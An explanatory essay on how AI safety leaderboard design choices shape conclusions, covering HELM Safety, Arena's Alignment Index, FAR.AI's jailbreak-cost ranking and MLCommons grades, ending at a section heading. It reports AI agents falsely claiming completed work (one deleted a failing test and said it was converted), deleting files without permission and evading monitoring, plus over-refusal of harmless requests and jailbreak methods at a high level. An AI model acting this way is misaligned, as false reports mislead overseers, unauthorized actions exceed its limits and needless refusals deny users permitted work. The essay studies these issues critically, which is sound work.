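# How leaderboard design choices shape what people believe about AI model safety

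## What a safety leaderboard is and who reads it

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by a score. The models are mostly large language models, programs that respond to a written request (a prompt) with text and, increasingly, by acting on a computer. Most leaderboards rank models by ability, such as how well they write code or how many exam questions they get right. A safety leaderboard is one whose makers present the score as a measure of safe behaviour, such as how often a model refuses to help with a fraud. Most of these tables are based on at least one benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

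Computer scientists have long ranked systems by benchmark, and *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models. Safety is harder to rank this way than ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test of ability describes what a model can do, but a test of safety also needs a view about what counts as harm. A more capable model can therefore rate as less safe. In the paper's example, GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but could also help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not.

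### How a row comes about

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, follows the usual steps, starting from five existing benchmarks (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*). One of them, HarmBench, consists of 321 prompts, each a request for something harmful. The operators send the prompts to every model on the list and collect the answers.

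Someone then has to decide which answers are failures. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers have to be read. For these, HELM Safety uses a judge model, an AI model that decides whether another model's answer counts as a failure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a paper on testing how models behave in difficult situations, describes this as now standard practice. It cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Those preferences were about which chat answers people liked better, so a judge model could predict them well and still be poor at spotting dangerous chemistry.

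The verdicts are combined into a number. The simplest is a failure rate, the share of test attempts in which a model does what it should not. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on such pass-or-fail proportions. These count an answer that helps with shoplifting the same as one that helps with nerve gas. *Pressure Reveals Character* uses graded judgements instead.

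Operators who test several categories usually want to combine the results into one aggregate score. To do this, they must give each category a weight, which sets how much it counts toward the score. Even a plain average involves a choice of weights, because it counts every category equally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, averages six tests of risky behaviour into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

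Models are ranked by sorting their scores. Each row of the *Alignment Leaderboard*, which covers 37 behaviours, shows a rank, the model's name, a pass rate, the number of scenarios, a score and a "weak spot". Readers have to look elsewhere for anything else they might want, such as the wording of the prompts. Higher numbers are not always better, since a high pass rate is good on that table but a high Risk Index is bad.

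Leaderboard operators often do no testing of their own. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,045 leaderboards on all subjects, not just safety, and found that in 62% of them the operators took in results produced by others, either from research papers or from the developers themselves. That figure is high largely because 566 of the leaderboards came from one website, Papers With Code, which works this way by default. In 41%, the operators tested models centrally, as HELM does (some leaderboards do both). The team also confirmed 476 operational faults, including two identical copies of the same ranking on an older HELM leaderboard.

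### Four kinds of ranking

Fixed-benchmark leaderboards, such as HELM Safety and the CAIS Risk Index, give every model the same prompts and score each model separately. If the prompts are public, other people can repeat the test, but developers can also train models on them.

Some leaderboards rank models by user votes rather than against an answer key. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a user asks two anonymous models the same question and votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes, more than 82 million by June 2026, into a score for each model.

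Red-teaming contests pay people to make a model do something it should refuse. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from such contests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the score is the share of attempts that succeed. The contests have paid out over $1 million in prizes. Attackers adapt as they go, so models from different contests have not faced the same attacks.

Company scorecards grade the firm instead of the model. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The indicators cover governance and transparency as well as technical risk, so eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the grades more to judge vendors than to choose products.

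### HELM Safety and the rankings of 2026

HELM Safety appeared in November 2024. Several public leaderboards already gave fairly standard results for ability, but although there were many safety benchmarks, nothing ensured that the major models were tested on them. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models as of March 2024. Outside testers did not fill the gap either. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, published results for five models without naming them.

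The Stanford team checked whether the developers of 24 prominent models, or the benchmarks' creators, had published results for those models on the five benchmarks the team had chosen. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, 17 had a full result, and another nine had a result only for an earlier version of the model. Thirteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, had no results on any of the benchmarks, and no model had results on all five. Only three models had results on AnthropicRedTeam, all of them Anthropic's own. Many developers ran other tests of their own choosing, so a missing result does not mean that the developer tested nothing, but the gaps left readers in 2024 unable to compare the models.

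HELM Safety filled in the whole grid, with these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Risks it covers | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Discrimination | 58,492 questions | Multiple-choice accuracy and a bias score |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Sexual content, violence | 100 unsafe prompts | Judge model |
| HarmBench | Deception, fraud, violence, harassment | 321 unsafe prompts | Judge model |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Sexual content, violence, deception, harassment, discrimination | 38,961 attacks | Judge model |
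| XSTest | Discrimination, violence, fraud | 450 safe or unsafe prompts | Judge model |

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a list of unsafe prompts. XSTest therefore also includes harmless prompts that look suspicious, to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

Several public safety rankings appeared in 2026. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked models by how much it costs an attacker to defeat their safeguards. Two more rankings followed in early December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones. Arena ranked models by how often they carry out dangerous requests while working as agents, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

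### The case for ranking

The simplest argument for a safety leaderboard is that it lets readers compare models from different developers. FAR.AI observes that developers have tended to describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually comparing a model with its own previous version. This can show a customer that a model has improved, but not whether it is better protected than a competitor's. Running the same tests on every model allows what CAIS calls "apples-to-apples comparisons".

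Independence matters because developers report little about their own models. The best figures concern social impact, which overlaps with safety but also includes topics like energy use and labour conditions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored the detail of each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. The team searched for outside work topic by topic, so it mostly found studies that had something to report, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The gap is still wide, though, and it appeared in all seven topics.

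Safety leaderboards can also put pressure on developers. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A public ranking ties safety tests to product adoption if buyers read it. FAR.AI hopes to make security a race that developers want to win, and the Future of Life Institute publishes recommendations for each company beside that company's progress. These are intentions, not evidence that developers respond. If they do, they will try to raise their scores, and Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

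### Developers, journalists and officials

Developers who train models check a leaderboard for their own position, while those who build products on other companies' models use it to choose a supplier. Artificial Analysis says this second use is the purpose of its index. Few of the developers choosing a supplier check the results. Reuel and colleagues say it is common to adopt a model based on reported evaluations, partly because reading them takes no computation.

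Journalists pass rankings on to people who will never open the table. Publishers know this and prepare for it: Gray Swan offers press kits with a summary, charts, data, a citation line and logo files. What reaches the public may be little more than a headline, such as the one on Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), which goes on to report that open models fared worst. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download and run.)

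Officials are the readers who can attach consequences to a score. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum standard of safeguards in public procurement, or use results to focus limited testing budgets on the weakest models. Reuel and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk.

### What a score measures and what a reader infers

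No leaderboard directly measures what all these readers want to know. A procurement officer, for example, wants to know whether a model will cause harm in a benefits office. The score records how the model answered a particular list of prompts on particular days, as graded by a particular judge. Yu and colleagues complain that the language around benchmarks conflates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general.

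Inferring real-world harm from a model's test results takes several steps, and each can fail. The test prompts may not resemble other prompts of the same type. Users may make such requests rarely or constantly, and when Yu and colleagues account for how common harmful requests are in practice, systems with similar failure rates can differ tenfold in implied risk. A failure also may not cause any damage, so halving a model's toxicity score, in their example, need not halve the harm. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed set out limits of this sort.

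Some publishers warn readers about the limits of their results. FAR.AI calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring in training and use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Reports of a result do not always include such warnings. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave no company more than a C+, but *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) introduced the front-runner as "the safest AI company in the world". The grades show only that it scored highest of nine companies on the institute's indicators. The claim that it is the safest in the world is an inference, which may be right or wrong.

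A small example shows how much a design choice can change a result. The table below gives invented failure counts for three invented models, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each model answered the same prompts once, in three categories: severe misuse (such as help with weapons), fraud and harassment.

| Invented model | Severe misuse (100 prompts) | Fraud (400 prompts) | Harassment (500 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
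| Alder | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Birch | 1 | 24 | 35 |
| Cedar | 3 | 16 | 25 |

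## Deciding what "safety" covers

Each of the three invented models has the lowest failure rate in one category: Birch on severe misuse (1%), Cedar on fraud (4%) and Alder on harassment (2%). An operator who tested only one of these categories could still publish a "safety leaderboard", and the choice of category would decide which model came first.

Real leaderboards differ in scope at least as much, from Artificial Analysis's index of refusals to the Future of Life Institute's grades for companies.

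### What existing benchmarks test

Leaderboards that reuse existing benchmarks inherit their gaps. To look for those gaps, Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand, recording which kinds of risk each one tests for, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its measurements to the real world. They classified the risks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

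| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Risks that researchers have already verified and can test with preset prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Behaviour that researchers expect but do not yet understand well | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but rarely tested as safety problems | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

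The first row makes up 81% of the total. A typical benchmark in this row checks for bias with sentence templates or tries a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The 33 in the second row mostly search for new ways to trigger familiar failures, for instance by having a program rewrite prompts until one works. The counts are rough, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat them as trends, but an imbalance of 170 to 2 would remain even if many benchmarks were miscoded.

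A preset list of failures to test for keeps comparisons fair, but a model can lose points only for failures that someone thought of in advance, so a high score is weak evidence that it avoids others. The format also limits what is tested, because in 68% of the benchmarks the tester sends one message and grades one reply, although people often use chatbots over many turns.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks go beyond pass-or-fail scoring to distinguish how severe a failure is, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the severity levels they use.

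### Refusals and real-world harm

Yu and colleagues trace the gap between scores and real harm to a chain of proxies, measurable stand-ins for things that are harder to measure. A benchmark's makers first replace "safety" with a set of prompts, then replace the model's behaviour on those prompts with a number, such as a refusal rate.

When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, it may take an action before it refuses. 凤凰网 reports that this happened in 29.5% of cases in Arena's December test of 15 open-weight models. A leaderboard operator who counted only final refusals would record all of those cases as successes.

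To allow for how often people make each type of request, Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this type

Yu and colleagues tried their formula on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content also made up 5.93% of real queries, compared with 0.05% for self-harm. Multiplying failure rate by query share gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, which is roughly 800 times as many. Yu and colleagues report a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from their formula.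 These rates also don't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many sexual ones.

Whether a reader wants this correction depends on the decision they face. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, because the team put the share of use at 59% for OpenAI's platform and 3% for Anthropic's. A health official might want the burden estimate, which indicates where the most teenagers could be affected. A school choosing between the two models should ignore it, because the difference comes from popularity.

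The review ends with ten recommendations. On coverage, Yu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to list the risks they leave out, search more openly for new failures, and treat known machine-learning problems, such as worse performance on data unlike the training data, as safety problems where they could cause harm. On risk, they ask makers to call a failure rate an observed frequency rather than a probability, adjust it for how common the requests are, justify severity scales, and allow a margin for uncertainty.

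The remaining four recommendations are about measurement. Makers should define each harm and say whose values determine what counts as one, record the exact versions of the model and judge, draw prompts from real use, and revise the test with the people it concerns. Some of this is expensive, but a leaderboard operator could list the exclusions and define the harms in an afternoon, and those two steps would do the most to stop readers from misunderstanding the title.

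### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index shows how far a title can reach beyond its contents. Arena released it on 8 October 2026, comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own work. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena looks for three behaviours:

- The agent does something the user did not ask for.
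- It attributes a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- It falsely claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion".

Arena's own examples include agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have run checks they never ran.

The index is one of several agent leaderboards that Arena scores using signals from users' sessions. The signals for another of these leaderboards, described in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), include whether the agent completed the task and whether the user praised it or complained. Arena argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Real sessions reduce this problem because a user's request to fix a spreadsheet looks less like a test. However, ordinary work gives a model few chances to do anything rare and serious.

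AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, which covers much more than these three behaviours. The benchmark in *Pressure Reveals Character*, for instance, has 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction from people) and scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Arena's three behaviours mostly concern honesty and following instructions.

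Officials may have learned the word from a guide such as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It explains misalignment through experiments in which researchers threaten a model with shutdown or give it a chance to evade oversight. Investors also got a broad reading from HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), which described the index as "intended to measure how AI can deviate from human values". Arena encouraged this reading when it announced its funding. IT之家 reports that the company said the world needed a neutral party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that Arena was taking on that role.

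The largest omission is harm that the user wants. An agent can commit fraud for its user without showing any of the three behaviours, provided it does only what the user asked, cites its sources correctly and reports its progress honestly. Arena covers this in its separate agent safety ranking, which uses 735 dangerous requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. The models complied in between 3.6% and 44.2% of runs. Separating the two tables is sensible, but the words "alignment" and "safety" don't make clear which one covers fraud.

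Leaderboards with the same name can also measure different things. The Alignment Index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page scores models on four dimensions drawn from the European Union's AI Act and other European sources. A developer could truthfully advertise a high rank on "the Alignment Index" and leave buyers unsure which index it meant.

The phrase "deceptive completion" has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it implies an intention to mislead. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied much the same behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions and called it "overselling success". Severe cases turned up in about 2% of sessions. In one case, an agent failed to convert a software test, deleted it, and said it had converted the tests. The agent's written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so the false claim was not made out of ignorance. When no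 such reasoning is available, a false claim may be a mistake, and Zhang's term covers both kinds of false claim.

### Preferred models are not always safer

Readers who cannot find a suitable safety leaderboard may fall back on a general ranking and assume that the model people like best is also safe. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Preferred, Not Safer*. More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on which of two anonymous answers to a clinical question was better. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 meant that the answer was unsafe or could mislead, and the team counted it as a failure.

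The team ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. These are the top three and bottom two of the 12 models with published results:

| Preference rank | Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% |
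| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The clinicians' favourite had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all 12. Across the full list, the rank correlation between preference and either failure rate is close to zero. (Elhassan and colleagues report −0.64 for harmlessness, which does not match the failure rates they publish.)

The models behind these figures did not all answer the same questions, a serious weakness that Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Models that can read images, such as GPT-4o, also had to interpret heart traces, a task on which 89.9% of answers failed. Part of GPT-4o's poor record is therefore due to harder questions.

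The individual votes avoid this problem because each clinician scored both answers to the same question. In 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the less harmless answer only 4.0% of the time and the less accurate one 2.1% of the time. They chose the more harmless answer in 54% of comparisons, and the two answers tied on harmlessness in the other 42%. When the answers differed on harmlessness, clinicians therefore chose the more harmless one about 93% of the time. This result is much more favorable to preference votes than the paper's title suggests, although a clinician who liked an answer may also have scored it generously.

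When answers tie on safety, something else has to decide the vote. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where 1 would be perfect prediction). They call the first set surface features. That label seems wrong for completeness, since a medical answer that leaves out a warning can be dangerous.

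To correct the ranking, the team reversed every vote in which a clinician had preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several more cautious models moved up and some persuasive but weaker ones moved down. In the comparisons with complete data, at most about 6% of votes would qualify for reversal, so a few changes were enough to alter the order. Arena made a comparable adjustment in July 2026, when it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

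### How refusals fare in votes

Refusals had almost no effect on the clinicians' votes, but they were rare, and the clinicians were asking legitimate questions. The public penalises refusals more. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. He trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds, such as a model being unable to do the task. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and also less often than technical refusals. Users were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

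Making a model refuse more requests can lower its rank on a vote-based leaderboard. The lower-ranked model is not necessarily safer, because some of the refusals users vote down are of harmless requests, and voting those down is reasonable. The votes don't distinguish these from refusals of harmful requests, so a preference ranking can't show whether a model ranks higher because it answers harmful requests or because it refuses fewer harmless ones.

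### Safety scores that rise with ability

Even a leaderboard made up entirely of safety tests may largely repeat a ranking by general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They combined many models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that captures the most variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

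Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; ETHICS, a test of moral judgement; and Chatbot Arena, which some researchers had treated as a measure of alignment. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks had much weaker links to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models were rated as more dangerous. A leaderboard operator's choice of tests could therefore produce a safety ranking that follows capability, has little relation to it, or reverses it.

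One reply is that a safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. If more capable models make fewer mistakes about drug doses, they are safer in that respect, and a hospital would want a leaderboard to reflect it. The correlation is a better reason to doubt a developer who claims credit for safety work than to doubt the test's value to a buyer who just wants fewer errors. Another reply is that the developers with the most money for capability may also spend the most on safety training. Their models would then do well on both capability and safety tests even if the tests measured separate things.

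Rankings published in 2026 offer a rough check of the safetywashing argument on newer models, and the evidence is mixed. Arena reports that alignment is improving across generations, as the argument would predict. Some improvement would also be expected because an agent that finishes a task cannot falsely claim that it did. But the top models rank differently on alignment and coding. OpenAI models took several of the leading places on the Alignment Index in October, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. On the Coding Index of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second and the best OpenAI model was sixth, although some of the models had changed in between.

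EuroSafeAI's safety scores rise with newer model generations for only some developers. OpenAI's rise from 71 for GPT-5.3 Chat to 75 for GPT-5.4 and 76 for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 70, below the older V3.2 at 73, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 67, below Gemini 2.5 Flash at 73. These comparisons do not repeat the 2024 analysis, which would need a capability score for every model. They are enough to show that a safety ranking need not simply reproduce a capability ranking, and that operators should check theirs by publishing the correlation between safety and capability scores.

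### Choosing a label

The easiest way to spot a mismatch between an index's title and its contents is to imagine a model that does something terrible of the kind the title describes. If the model would keep its score, the title is too broad. The competent fraudster, for example, would keep its score on the Alignment Index. A superlative is another warning sign. When CAIS reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on its index of six risk tests, it said this made the model "the current safest frontier model", a description that also covers every risk the six tests leave out.

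Labels that name the behaviour avoid most of this:

| Published label | What the operator counts | Narrower label |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Index (Arena) | Unrequested actions, wrong attributions, false claims of completion | Unrequested actions and false reports by agents |
| Agent safety ranking (Arena) | Help given with cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations | Agents' compliance with harmful requests |
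| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | Accuracy of refusals |
| Safest frontier model (CAIS) | Average of six tests of risky behaviour | Lowest average on six risk tests |

The narrower labels are duller, so an operator who wants press coverage has a reason to avoid them. A short name can still work if it always appears with a precise description. Zhang's title refers to measuring "misalignment", a term as broad as Arena's, but the summary beneath it lists two behaviours, overselling success and evading monitoring, and gives the number of sessions.

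## Choosing the number reported for each model

On the severe-misuse prompts, the invented models Alder, Cedar and Birch had failure rates of 6%, 3% and 1%, which makes Alder look six times as bad as Birch. A leaderboard operator could also report that they behaved safely 94%, 97% and 99% of the time, which makes the models look similar.

Both versions at least rank the models in the same order. Other units may rank them differently, because they depend on information that a single run through the prompts doesn't provide, such as whether a model that refused a request would comply on a second try.

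### One attempt or several

Arena's agent safety ranking of 3 December 2026 reports results for both one attempt and five attempts at each request. According to 凤凰网, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models. The models worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access, and other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

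The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Given five tries at each request, they complied at least once with 28.8% of requests on average. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the worst performer, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. A journalist could cite the same test to report that this model goes along with dangerous requests less than half the time, or that it will carry out about two-thirds of them.

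If every try had the same chance of success, p, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries would be:

1 − (1 − p)^K

For MiniMax M3.1 Flash this gives 1 − 0.558^5, or about 95%, far above the 68.3% that Arena found. The formula overshoots because the model's failures cluster on certain requests. Its 44.2% compliance rate per run and the 68.3% figure imply that it complied in about 1,624 of 3,675 runs, all from about 502 of the 735 requests. It complied with those requests a little over three times in five, on average, and refused the other 233 or so every time. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, it would have refused only about 40 of them every time.

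Clustering also makes it impossible to calculate a five-try rate from a one-attempt rate. The best performer, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs. Its five-try rate could be as low as 3.6%, if the same requests succeeded every time, or as high as 18%, if no request succeeded twice. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came second at 8.4%, the range is 8.4% to 42%, so the two models could swap places if ranked by five-try rate.

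Two more invented models show how this happens. Dogwood always complies with 12% of requests and never with the rest. Elm has a 5% chance of complying with any request, every time someone asks.

| Invented model | Failure rate on one attempt | At least one failure in 5 | At least one failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Elm | 5% | 23% | 64% |

Elm is safer than Dogwood if people ask once, but less safe if they keep asking. Real models fall between the two, and a low one-attempt rate can be nearly meaningless against a determined attacker. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a month-long contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. About 3% of more than 2 million chats produced a violation, but contestants got every agent to break its rules.

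Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate from one attempt and a success rate over many attempts measure different things. They liken comparing the two to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They found such a comparison in a well-known paper on jailbreaks, which reported that its new method succeeded 89% of the time and an older method 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had only one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

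They also asked an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the questions, the model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful. An earlier study, which used a different judge, found 31% with a single try. Some of the questions were innocuous (one was a request for tips on adult dating apps), so neither percentage is a good measure of danger, but the increase shows how much repetition alone can raise the reported rate.

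Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell how the "attack success rate" was computed in the papers they reviewed. A few extra words would fix this, as in Gray Swan's label, "chance of a break within one attempt".

Arena's five tries probably understate what a persistent person could do, because they repeat the same request without rephrasing it after a refusal. Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way.

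### The cost of a successful attack

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard reports a price instead of a rate. For the test behind it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then randomly combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 mixtures, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

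Running every mixture on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the mixtures in stages. They tested each one on 8 requests in a field, and if it worked on at least half, they tested it on another 24. Mixtures that worked on at least half of those 24 were tested on all 72. The team counted a mixture as a "universal jailbreak", meaning an attack that works reliably across a field, if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. The dollar figure estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend, on average, to find one by random search.

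| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random mixtures | Among 500 expert mixtures | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A price is easy to understand, since readers can see at once that almost anyone could afford $58. It also shows large differences between well-defended and poorly defended models, which may be hard to see when all the failure rates are low. And because an attack has to work on most requests to count, a single lucky success doesn't make a model look broken.

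The dollar figures look more precise than the method allows, though. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures give a relative comparison rather than an absolute price. An amateur would first have to build the toolkit, which would cost far more than $58. An expert might need to spend less, since 77% of the expert's mixtures worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The kind of attacker also affects the gap between models. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the expert found only 1.7 times as many.

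The test found a price for breaking two of the four models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the other two, so the $14,000 listed for each is the least that finding one would probably cost, calculated from how much searching had already failed. More searching without success would raise the figure even if the models stayed the same. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, encourages readers to mistake $14,000 for the price of breaking Claude Fable 5 by stating that "every frontier AI model has a price to break".

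The post also describes the $58 attack as drawing harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". But the technical report requires an attack to succeed in only one of the five fields, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in just one. In biology, even the expert's mixtures produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The 75% threshold also hides some differences between models. A model whose safeguards fail on 70% of requests under the best attack gets the same entry as a model that refuses everything.

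### Grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gives models grades instead of rates or prices. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests chat models on 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Peter Mattson of MLCommons wanted grades that were "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

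Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the reference is a composite of two models, the best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (small enough for many people to run). A model's grade depends on how many of its responses break the rules compared with the reference:

| Grade | Rule-breaking responses | Systems with this grade |
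|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | 0 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 4 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 8 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 2 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | 1 |

Suppose a reference model failed on 2 of the 100 severe-misuse prompts in the invented example. Birch, with 1 failure, and Cedar, with 3, would both get a Good, although Cedar failed three times as often. Alder, with 6, would get a Fair. All three are exactly on a grade boundary, so one more failure would drop Cedar to Fair or Alder to Poor, and one fewer would raise Birch to Excellent. Using more prompts would make such jumps rarer, but two nearly identical models could still get different grades.

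A benchmark's designers choose the cutoffs between ratings. In the April 2024 trial version, the worst rating began at four times as many failures as the reference, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). A model with 3.5 times as many failures as the reference would have received the worst rating in December but not in April.

Relative grades can also change when the model doesn't. If a better reference failed on only 1 of the 100 prompts, Cedar would fall to Fair and Alder to Poor. This makes relative grades better suited to a buyer who wants to know whether a model is good by current standards than to an official who wants to know whether it is safe enough, because a Good could mean a failure rate of 1% one year and 0.1% another. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold. MLCommons warns that a good grade means a system's risk is lower than the reference's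 or about the same, not that the system is free of risk.

The reference may also be easier to beat than its description suggests. Gemma 2 9b, an open-weight model with about 9 billion parameters, received a grade of Very Good, which means it had fewer than half as many failures as a composite of the best models in its size class.

There is still a strong argument for grades. MLCommons reports substantial uncertainty from its choice of prompts, errors by its judge models and variation in the answers, so a ranking of the eight systems graded Good would mostly reflect noise. Grades also make large differences easy to see. Mistral Large got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer can see that the filter is worth having.

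### How the judge model changes the number

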